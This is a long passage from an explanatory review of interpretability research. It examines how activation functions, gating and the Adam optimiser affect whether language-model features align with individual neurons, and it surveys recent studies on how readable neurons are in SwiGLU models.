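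They also prove that specialisation occurs in a simplified case, with ReLU neurons, very small initial weights and the same cubic target curve in every cluster. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons hardly affect one another, so each neuron's weights turn in the direction that increases its own correlation with the target. That correlation contains the cube of the neuron's alignment with each cluster's predictive direction, so splitting the weights evenly between two clusters gives only about half the correlation of concentrating them on one. This cubic is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, so a neuron without an activation function would have no correlation to increase. The proof concerns the direction of the weights early in training. It doesn't cover GELU or gated units, and it doesn't show that the neurons fire only on their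 own clusters.

### Why the two rankings differ

GELU ranks first for specialisation and last for monosemanticity. The rankings can differ because specialisation depends only on the direction of the input weights, while monosemanticity depends on when neurons fire, which the bias and activation function also affect. A ReLU neuron with input weight only on coordinate 32 has a perfect specialisation score for cluster 7. But coordinate 32 varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, so the neuron fires equally on all 25 and scores only 0.04 for monosemanticity.

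To fire mainly on cluster 7, the neuron also needs a weight on coordinate 7 and a threshold. Suppose its pre-activation is 2x₇ + x₃₂ − 2. On cluster 7 this is x₃₂ plus a little noise, so it is positive about half the time. On the other clusters it is centred on −2 and rarely positive. Ignoring the small noise in coordinate 7, a ReLU neuron draws 78% of its squared activation from cluster 7. A GELU neuron with the same weights draws only 63%, because it gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero, and their squares add up over 24 clusters. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten would make the GELU neuron behave almost like the ReLU one, so this leakage depends on scale, as the strength of the tie did earlier.

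The percentages also depend on how many neurons are active. Nearly all the ReLU neurons are active, against about a tenth of the GELU and ReGLU neurons and a sixteenth of the SwiGLU neurons. The ReLU network's low 16% is therefore about 610 specialised neurons, compared with 335 for GELU, 180 for ReGLU and 144 for SwiGLU. The ReLU network also has the most monosemantic neurons, about 400, compared with 153 for GELU, 172 for ReGLU and 103 for SwiGLU. So ReLU has the lowest share of clean neurons but the highest number. The share matters for interpreting a given active neuron, and the number matters for finding at least one clean neuron per cluster.

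Neither figure accounts for how much each neuron contributes, so the 84% of active ReLU neurons that are not specialised could contribute a lot or very little. The cut-off for activity is also only a rough guide to importance. When Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the 217 inactive neurons from the ReLU network, its test error rose from 0.054 to 0.085. Refitting the output weights of the remaining neurons brought it back down. Removing the inactive neurons from the gated networks had almost no effect, although there were over 3,600 of them.

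The networks also differ in how well they learned the task, so differences of a few percentage points between them mean little. Test error was 0.054 for ReLU, 0.023 for GELU, 0.012 for ReGLU and 0.005 for SwiGLU. The ReLU network's training error was 0.004, so it overfitted badly, and some of its unspecialised neurons may be due to overfitting more than to any property of ReLU.

### Clusters that do not line up with the input coordinates

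In the experiment above, the features lie along individual input coordinates. This makes the weights easy to read, but it may also help produce the result. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained with Adam, which adjusts each weight separately and so could favour weight vectors with a few large entries.

Their second experiment removes this possibility. It has 50 clusters but only 40 input coordinates, 20 for identifying the cluster and 20 for predicting the target. Fifty directions cannot all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so both the cluster means and the predictive directions overlap. The two closest means are about 73 degrees apart. A neuron now has to combine many input coordinates to read one cluster's features.

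A third experiment has the same arrangement, except that each target depends on three predictive directions instead of one. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Unit | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialised) | Both (% of active) | Both, with three predictive directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,332 | 22 | 99.5 | 22 | 24 |
| GELU | 502 | 75 | 65 | 49 | 56 |
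| ReGLU | 399 | 75 | 99 | 75 | 95 |
| SwiGLU | 692 | 40 | 69 | 27 | 36 |

Specialisation persists, and random weight directions still almost never produce it, so it does not depend on features matching the input coordinates. The ranking of the units is less stable. ReGLU now matches GELU for specialisation, and SwiGLU falls from second to third. SwiGLU again has the lowest test error, at 0.004, even though its neurons are not the most specialised.

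In all three experiments, neurons fire more exclusively with the sharp function than with the smooth one. Specialised neurons are more often monosemantic with ReLU than with GELU, and with ReGLU than with SwiGLU. With three predictive directions, for example, the shares are 99.8% for ReLU and 80% for GELU, and 100% for ReGLU and 57% for SwiGLU. This fits the argument from erasure, because a function that outputs exactly zero below its threshold can silence a neuron on the wrong clusters. The results support the view that smooth functions weaken the link between features and neurons, at least as measured by firing.

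### Does gating blur neurons?

The results count against the claim that gating makes neurons less selective. ReGLU keeps ReLU's threshold function and adds a multiplication. In all three comparisons, the share of active neurons that are both specialised and monosemantic is higher with ReGLU, rising from 10% to 42%, from 22% to 75% and from 24% to 95%. The test is also stricter for gated neurons, because both of their readings have to match the same cluster.

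Gating suits this task because a ReGLU neuron can detect the cluster with its gate and read the predictive coordinate with its value branch, instead of doing both with a single weighted sum and a threshold. The second reading makes the neuron more specific, much like the "double checking" that Gerstner and Schütze describe.

For smooth functions, the effect of gating is mixed. Going from GELU to SwiGLU raises the combined share from 36% to 41% in the first experiment, but lowers it from 49% to 27% in the second and from 56% to 36% in the third. Part of the drop may come from the stricter test for gated units, and part from the value branch, which multiplies the nonzero outputs that a SiLU gate produces for negative inputs. SwiGLU, which most language models use, may therefore align features with neurons less well than a plain GELU layer does, although gating itself does not have this effect.

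*Sparsity Moves Computation* found a difference in the other direction on a task with no clusters. Its one-layer transformers learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which networks usually do using waves of a few frequencies. Gated neurons scored an average of 0.17 for concentration on one frequency, compared with 0.34 for neurons in a plain layer with the same number of parameters. Both kinds of network reached nearly 100% accuracy. The averages for single training runs had standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12 over five runs, so the gap is only suggestive.

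The measure may also understate how specialised gated neurons are. If both branches receive a wave of frequency k, their product contains a wave of frequency 2k, and the curvature of the gate adds waves of frequency k and 3k. A gated neuron that receives only one frequency can therefore spread its response over several. Abedsoltan and colleagues avoid this problem by judging specialisation from the input weights. Still, the two results together suggest that the effect of gating depends on the task. Tasks that involve reading one signal only when another is present favour gated neurons, but modular addition may not.

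Clean neurons are also easier to get from synthetic clusters than from language. The first experiment has about 164 neurons per cluster and the second has 82, so unrelated clusters don't need to share a neuron. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas features in text overlap and come in degrees. The clusters are also far apart. In the first experiment, the coordinate that identifies a cluster differs by eight standard deviations between members and non-members. The irrelevant predictive coordinates are always present as noise, which penalises any neuron that responds to the wrong ones. The experiments started from very small weights, the condition under which the proof of specialisation works. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not try a rotation-symmetric function like Bird's. Adam also treats each neuron's weights separately, so it could have contributed to the alignment alongside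 the activation function.

If the specialised neurons in the first experiment were divided evenly among the clusters, each cluster would have about 24 in the ReLU network and about six in the SwiGLU network. Alignment here then means that several neurons each respond mainly to the same cluster, not that any single neuron's axis is the cluster's direction. Understanding one of these neurons tells us what it responds to, but we would need to understand the whole group to know what the network does with the cluster.

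Abedsoltan and colleagues never used more clusters than neurons. The models of Elhage and colleagues give some idea of what would happen if they had. In those models, which had about half as many neurons as features or fewer, ReLU neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer. Repeating the comparison by Abedsoltan and colleagues with thousands of rare clusters and a few hundred neurons would show whether the advantage of gated units persists under superposition.

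## Swapping the activation function in language models, and other causes of alignment

Experiments on small networks can show that an activation function can organise features around neurons, but not how much it matters in a language model trained on text with an optimiser such as Adam. In the best-known test, Anthropic trained language models in 2022 with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Researchers have since found that some coordinates stand out even in the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts, so training can evidently favour particular axes by itself.

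### A function that makes neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from GELU, which is approximately z·sigmoid(1.7z), and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer. They call the result SoLU. For neuron i,

SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The softmax weights add up to 1, so one neuron can have a large weight only if the others have small ones. For example, pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) give outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The two strong neurons split nearly all the weight, so their outputs are about half their pre-activations, and the weak neurons' outputs are close to zero.

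This competition penalises features that are spread over several neurons. A feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length. A feature of the same length spread evenly over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps 25%. ReLU would leave both vectors unchanged. Because each neuron's output depends on the others, SoLU is not an elementwise nonlinearity, and it should pull features towards neurons more strongly than ReLU, GELU or SiLU.

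On its own, SoLU made the neurons seem much clearer, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed the performance loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard mean and variance, right after SoLU. They then trained models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, using the same hyperparameters as their ordinary baselines. Each SoLU model performed about as well as a baseline within 5% of its size.

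### How raters judged the neurons

Elhage and colleagues compared 60 randomly chosen neurons from the SoLU model with 60 from the baseline at each of five model sizes, from one layer to 64. Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they had one or two minutes to look for a pattern in about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

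In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind across these four sizes, a gap of 25 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. In the 64-layer model the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a rise of about one standard error with 60 neurons of each kind. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

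The baselines did not have the extra LayerNorm, which complicates the comparison. Elhage and colleagues trained another 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share fell about halfway between the other two. Sixty neurons are too few to place it precisely, but some of the improvement may have come from the normalisation.

SoLU helped most in the early layers, where the team had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English word.

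### What the LayerNorm lets back in

LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so dividing every output by the same softmax denominator has no effect on what comes after it:

LN(SoLU(z)) = LN(z·e^z).

The next layer receives exactly what it would receive if each neuron computed z·e^z separately. The softmax changes only the values a researcher reads before the LayerNorm. Large pre-activations still dominate because z·e^z grows steeply. But a feature spread over many neurons is no longer lost, since the LayerNorm scales the small values back up when no strong neuron is active.

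Elhage and colleagues suspect that the LayerNorm after SoLU lets superposition return, with some features on single neurons and others hidden in small activations. One of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, covered one neuron and was not blind. But the result fits the changes in performance, which fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them.

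The raters saw only strong activations, so they could not have noticed hidden features of this kind. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for architectures that encourage clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is good evidence that changing the nonlinearity can change what neurons respond to most strongly, but it doesn't show that the layer as a whole had less superposition.

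*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later compared small SoLU and GELU models by joining the layers of one model to those of another through a trainable linear map. This revealed differences between the two activation functions that were hard to see in downstream task performance. Two models can therefore perform alike and still organise their representations differently, but this test does not measure whether features align with individual neurons.

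### Swaps between ordinary activation functions

SoLU has not become standard, so swaps among ReLU, GELU and SiLU are more relevant to current models. Several experiments have compared these functions with model size and training data held fixed, but they measured performance and sparsity (the share of neurons that contribute little or nothing on a given token), not whether features align with neurons.

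Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with each of four activation functions from the family z·sigmoid(βz): SiLU, GELU, a sharper version with β = 8, and ReLU, which is the limit as β grows. Accuracy was similar for all four, but sparsity increased as the function approached ReLU.

Counting exact zeros is unfair to SiLU, which almost never outputs zero. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) instead skipped the neurons with the smallest contributions until the model's perplexity rose by 1%, and measured sparsity as the share skipped. They trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using either ReLU or SiLU in the gate. The ReLU models were sparser at every size. They averaged 54.6% on commonsense reasoning and 42.2% on reading comprehension, compared with 54.9% and 41.6% for the SiLU models.

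With more training data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models became denser, each approaching a limit. A comparison early in training would therefore understate the final difference. Luo and colleagues also found that deeper and narrower models were sparser, up to a point.

Sparsity is relevant to alignment. In an untrained ReLU layer with symmetric random weights and no biases, about half the outputs are zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues found more than 90% zeros in every layer of trained ReLU models. A random rotation of such sparse vectors would make nearly all their coordinates nonzero, so training has produced a pattern specific to the neuron axes. But sparse neurons can still be polysemantic. A neuron that is active on 6% of tokens could respond to six unrelated concepts, each present on 1% of tokens.

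Other recent studies that swapped the activation function measured only performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares ReLU and SiLU in models with 1.5 billion parameters and finds equal loss, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU at equal parameter counts and reports a net advantage of 15% to 20% for SwiGLU, which grew with the compute budget. Switching to ReLU to get readable neurons may therefore hurt performance in large models more than the earlier experiments suggested, which would make the switch harder to justify.

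None of these experiments examined what the neurons respond to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons, scored them, and tried different activation functions, including a sparse one, in the model being explained. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that changing the activation function improved the scores, but it gave no figures and did not say which functions helped. SoLU therefore remains the main controlled swap with published ratings of neurons, and it provides little evidence about how ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU rank.

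### Specialised coordinates without an activation function

The rival view is that training can produce specialised neurons where no activation function favours them. Robinson and Bonner (2025) argue for this in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, using vision models. They studied layer outputs that have no activation function by design, such as those of vision transformers, and did not remove activation functions from any network. The MLPs inside those transformers still contain nonlinearities. The specialised "neurons" they describe are coordinates of a layer's output, which in a transformer is the residual stream, not the hidden layer of an MLP.

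Robinson and Bonner's test uses brain scans of one person looking at photographs. They predict the scans from all of a model's coordinates, then keep only the coordinates with the largest regression weights and predict the scans again. If a small subset predicts almost as well as the full set, the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates. They repeat this after a random rotation, which removes any special role for the original axes, and after a rotation onto the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

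In some transformers, the original coordinates did much better than random ones and matched the principal components. The same transformer design showed more specialisation when trained to match images with text, or trained on unlabelled images, than when trained to classify labelled images. Robinson and Bonner conclude that specialisation depends on training and "not strictly on architecture".

This is good evidence that coordinates can specialise even where no nonlinearity acts on them. It is weaker evidence that coordinates align with features, because a few coordinates can carry most of the signal that predicts brain activity without each representing one concept. The models also differed in their training objectives and data, and Robinson and Bonner did not vary the optimiser, which they mention as a leading explanation.

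### Outliers in the residual stream

The suspicion about optimisers comes from work on language models. Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This was surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction, spread thinly across all the coordinates.

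In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold for outliers, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

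They then ruled out two explanations for the outliers. LayerNorm treats coordinates separately to a small extent, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that commutes with rotations. Limited numerical precision might favour keeping large and small features in different coordinates, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

A further experiment used models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. When each read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, only slight outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the original. The layers seem to produce outliers jointly when they share a set of axes, but the model doesn't need the outliers to perform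 well.

That left Adam as the main suspected cause. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and it divides the first average by the square root of the second. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step moves one weight by the learning rate η, so the step has length η. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves both weights by η, a step of length 1.41η. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either case. This example shows that Adam depends on the axes, but it doesn't explain why large activations should concentrate on them. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

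### Later tests of Adam

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. Adam needed about one sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why language-model developers don't just switch to SGD.

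*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser designed to keep Adam's speed without favouring the model's coordinate axes. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. The table gives results for a GPT-2 design with 130 million parameters. "Modified" attention adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so a head can attend to nothing. The normalisation layers learn either one scale for the whole vector or one for each coordinate.

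| Optimiser | Attention | Learned scales | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Modified | One | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | Modified | One | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | Modified | One | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | One | 323 | 27.3 |
| Adam | Modified | One per coordinate | 230 | 26.6 |
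| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

With modified attention and a single scale, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. This is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes can cause outliers. But Adam is not the only cause, since the last rows show that outliers return with OrthoAdam if the model has standard attention or a separate scale for each coordinate. Separate scales obviously make the axes special. The effect of attention is harder to explain, because its softmax acts across tokens and doesn't single out any residual-stream coordinate. In longer runs with OrthoAdam and standard attention, the outliers were mostly on the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 elsewhere.

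He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that both the optimiser and the architecture matter. In a model with 125 million parameters and ordinary LayerNorm, switching from Adam to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training, lowered kurtosis from 61 to 5 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table. Removing the normalisation layers while keeping Adam also lowered kurtosis. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard design and stayed below 10 in the redesigned one. He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that adapt each weight separately.

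The activation function seems to matter much less here. In models trained with Adam and standard attention, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 142 for tokens after the first in a GPT-2 design, which uses GELU, and 170 in a Llama 2 design of the same size, which uses SwiGLU. The designs also differ in other ways.

### Separating the optimiser from the activation function

The residual-stream results undermine the inference that a neuron is interpretable because of the activation function. Adam also gives the neuron axes of an MLP a special role, for a reason unrelated to the nonlinearity. Nearly every language model whose neurons researchers have studied was trained with Adam or a close relative, so in those models both influences act on the same axes.

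High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusually large, but it doesn't show that these outliers align with recognisable features. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the text, and suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature. *S2D* (2026) likewise treats the extreme magnitudes as mostly a by-product of optimisation, but allows that the underlying directions carry meaning. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse-autoencoder features line up with the outlier coordinates, so it is still unclear whether the outliers are aligned features.

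Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes of the residual stream is also a side effect that training doesn't need, whereas the nonlinearity would make an MLP's neuron axes special under any optimiser.

Two earlier results are hard to attribute to Adam. Bird's small autoencoders were trained with SGD and momentum, but their activations still gathered around the axes of an elementwise tanh. The SoLU models used the same hyperparameters as the baselines, so an optimiser bias common to both cannot by itself explain why their neurons differed. The activation function therefore has some influence of its own, though neither result shows how large it is for GELU or SwiGLU.

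Other parts of the architecture can also affect how well features align with neurons. In the modular-addition experiments of *Sparsity Moves Computation*, neurons in mixture-of-experts layers scored 0.48 for concentration on one frequency, compared with 0.34 in an ordinary layer. The difference came from routing inputs to separate experts, as the activation function and optimiser were unchanged. However, the ordinary layer's scores varied widely between runs.

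OrthoAdam would allow a direct test in language models. It computes its averages in random coordinates for every weight matrix, including those of the MLPs, so it does not favour the neuron axes. If the neurons of a GELU or SwiGLU model were as readable after training with OrthoAdam as with Adam, the optimiser could not be the main reason for their alignment. If they became much less readable, Adam would account for much of the alignment usually attributed to the activation function. Kaul and colleagues trained suitable models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but measured only the residual stream.

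## Are individual neurons readable in today's gated language models?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that single neurons in SwiGLU models are fairly good units of analysis, which we wouldn't expect if gating seriously weakened the tie between features and neurons. A few hundred neurons can account for a specific behaviour, and most of the neurons researchers have examined seem to have a main function that people can describe. But none of these studies compared gated and ungated models trained in the same way, so they don't show whether gating made neurons easier or harder to read.

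### Choosing the right coordinates

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared how many components a circuit needs when the components are neurons, SAE features or other coordinates. They noticed that earlier comparisons, in which neurons had done badly, used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_out has mixed the hidden neurons together. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on these residual-stream coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations just before W_out, which in a gated layer are the products f(g)·v.

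The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU and has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each had 32,768 features, eight times the number of residual-stream coordinates.

The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does", not "do". For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They measured the model's behaviour as the score (logit) of the correct verb form minus that of the other form.

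To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they replaced every component outside it with that component's average value and checked how much of the behaviour remained. To measure completeness, they replaced the components inside the circuit instead. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and this lead falls to zero when averages replace every component. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit has a lead of 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

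### Finding the agreement circuit

Testing every possible circuit is impractical, so Arora and colleagues estimated each component's importance and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients, a standard method. It changes a component in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of the behaviour over those steps, and multiplies this average by the total change in value.

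With this method, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP-output coordinates, even though the hidden layer has 3.5 times as many coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden layer's privileged basis. That is plausible, but the comparison involves two different spaces. Randomly rotating the hidden activations would be a closer test, because it would change only the axes.

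SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with a second method, RelP, which holds parts of the model constant while it computes the gradient. In SiLU(g) = g·sigmoid(g), RelP fixes the sigmoid at its current value s, so a SwiGLU neuron's output becomes s·g·v. Multiplying each branch's value by its gradient would give both the gate and the value branch a credit of s·g·v, for a total of twice the output, so RelP halves both. With g = 2 and v = 3, the neuron outputs 5.28 and each branch gets 2.64. The split affects how credit is traced back to earlier layers, but not the neuron's own score, which depends only on its output.

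With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit uses fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Neurons also did well when the method was given only the original sentences, without their counterparts. Further experiments on two Gemma 2 models, which use GeGLU, supported the same conclusions.

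The connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why a small circuit need not have clear neurons

The finding that neurons are "as sparse as SAEs" is about how many units a circuit needs, and it could be obtained without understanding any of the 200 neurons. Suppose one of them fires for both plural nouns and chemical formulas. The test sentences contain no formulas, so the neuron would look like a dedicated part of the agreement circuit, and its response to formulas would go unnoticed. Grammatical number may also be more likely than most features to have its own neurons, because the model needs it constantly.

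The result also depends on which SAEs were used. If neurons match SAE features, neurons may be better than researchers had thought, or the SAE features may be worse. Arora and colleagues suspect some of both, since SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and can split one concept over several features. The comparison still undermines the practical case for training an SAE before tracing a circuit, at least for simple behaviours.

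A second experiment looked more closely at what neurons mean, using the instruction-tuned version of the model and 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and looked up descriptions that another model had written for them. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

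They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Adjusting any of the groups except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the five groups' supposed roles. On most of the 50 questions, adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

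These interventions are good evidence that some neurons in a SwiGLU model have recognisable roles. They don't show how common such neurons are, because Arora and colleagues selected fewer than a tenth of the important neurons for their clear descriptions. The group names are also more precise than the descriptions. The two "Dallas" neurons were described as responding mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas. Both could help the model get from Dallas to Texas, but neither is a detector for Dallas.

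### Estimates of how many neurons have one job

To find out how common clear neurons are, researchers have to sample neurons without selecting for clarity. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, another SwiGLU model. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, since a gated neuron can have large outputs of either sign. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

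Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older GELU model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the result depends much more on how the neurons were judged.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and different criteria. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the more widely quoted jump from 1.7% to 90%, which compares different measures as well as different models.

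Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata previously attributed polysemanticity to superposition, which would combine unrelated concepts, but now thinks superposition explains little of it.

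Some neurons that fire on seemingly unrelated text turn out to have a simple explanation. Mowshowitz relates that Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr". A rater who couldn't decode the addresses or read Bengali would have called the neuron polysemantic. But looking for connections can also mislead, because a determined rater may find a common theme in almost any collection of texts.

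### Testing descriptions by prediction

One way to guard against this is to test whether a description predicts what a neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU neurons.

AI agents investigated neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used only a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, though, because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron fired only for Denver's sports teams.

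Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder simulation test. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting back its true activations repairs the damage. For the neuron's strong firings, they instead put back activations predicted token by token from its description, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions merely listed the neurons' known examples.

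Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's firings by circuit, based on which earlier neurons caused a firing and which later neurons it affected. This defines "one job" more precisely than a person's judgment of whether two texts are related. Most neurons had a single group, or "mode", or had one that mattered far more than the others. But they describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several jobs. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

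In this model, most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, those in the top or bottom 3%. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but it is about as large, in relative terms, as the whole improvement from ReLU to GEGLU in Shazeer's test, where log-perplexity fell by 2.6%. Weak activations therefore contribute something useful, though much less than their number would suggest.

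### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron may fire in many different situations and still have the same effect in all of them. The Anthropic note *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore studies what neurons contribute to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. It interprets each neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens and tests these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

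One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since password cracking and the Bible have little in common, but its output has a single function. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

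This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. An analyst who read the vector in the usual direction would get the wrong meaning.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is not directly comparable to Cammarata's 2% to 4%, because it is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. It would not count a neuron that fires for two unrelated reasons but always promotes the same word. It is also debatable whether "John" is one concept, since the program and the evangelist share little beyond the name.

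The measure does suit the way an MLP works, because a neuron whose output vector combined two unrelated concepts would tend to add both whenever it fired with a given sign. The low figure suggests that few output vectors are mixed in this way. Gating doesn't change the output vector, so the result supports interpreting neurons in gated models but is less informative about whether a second input reading makes their firing harder to understand.

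Shone and Dunlap also looked at where models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many individually readable neurons.

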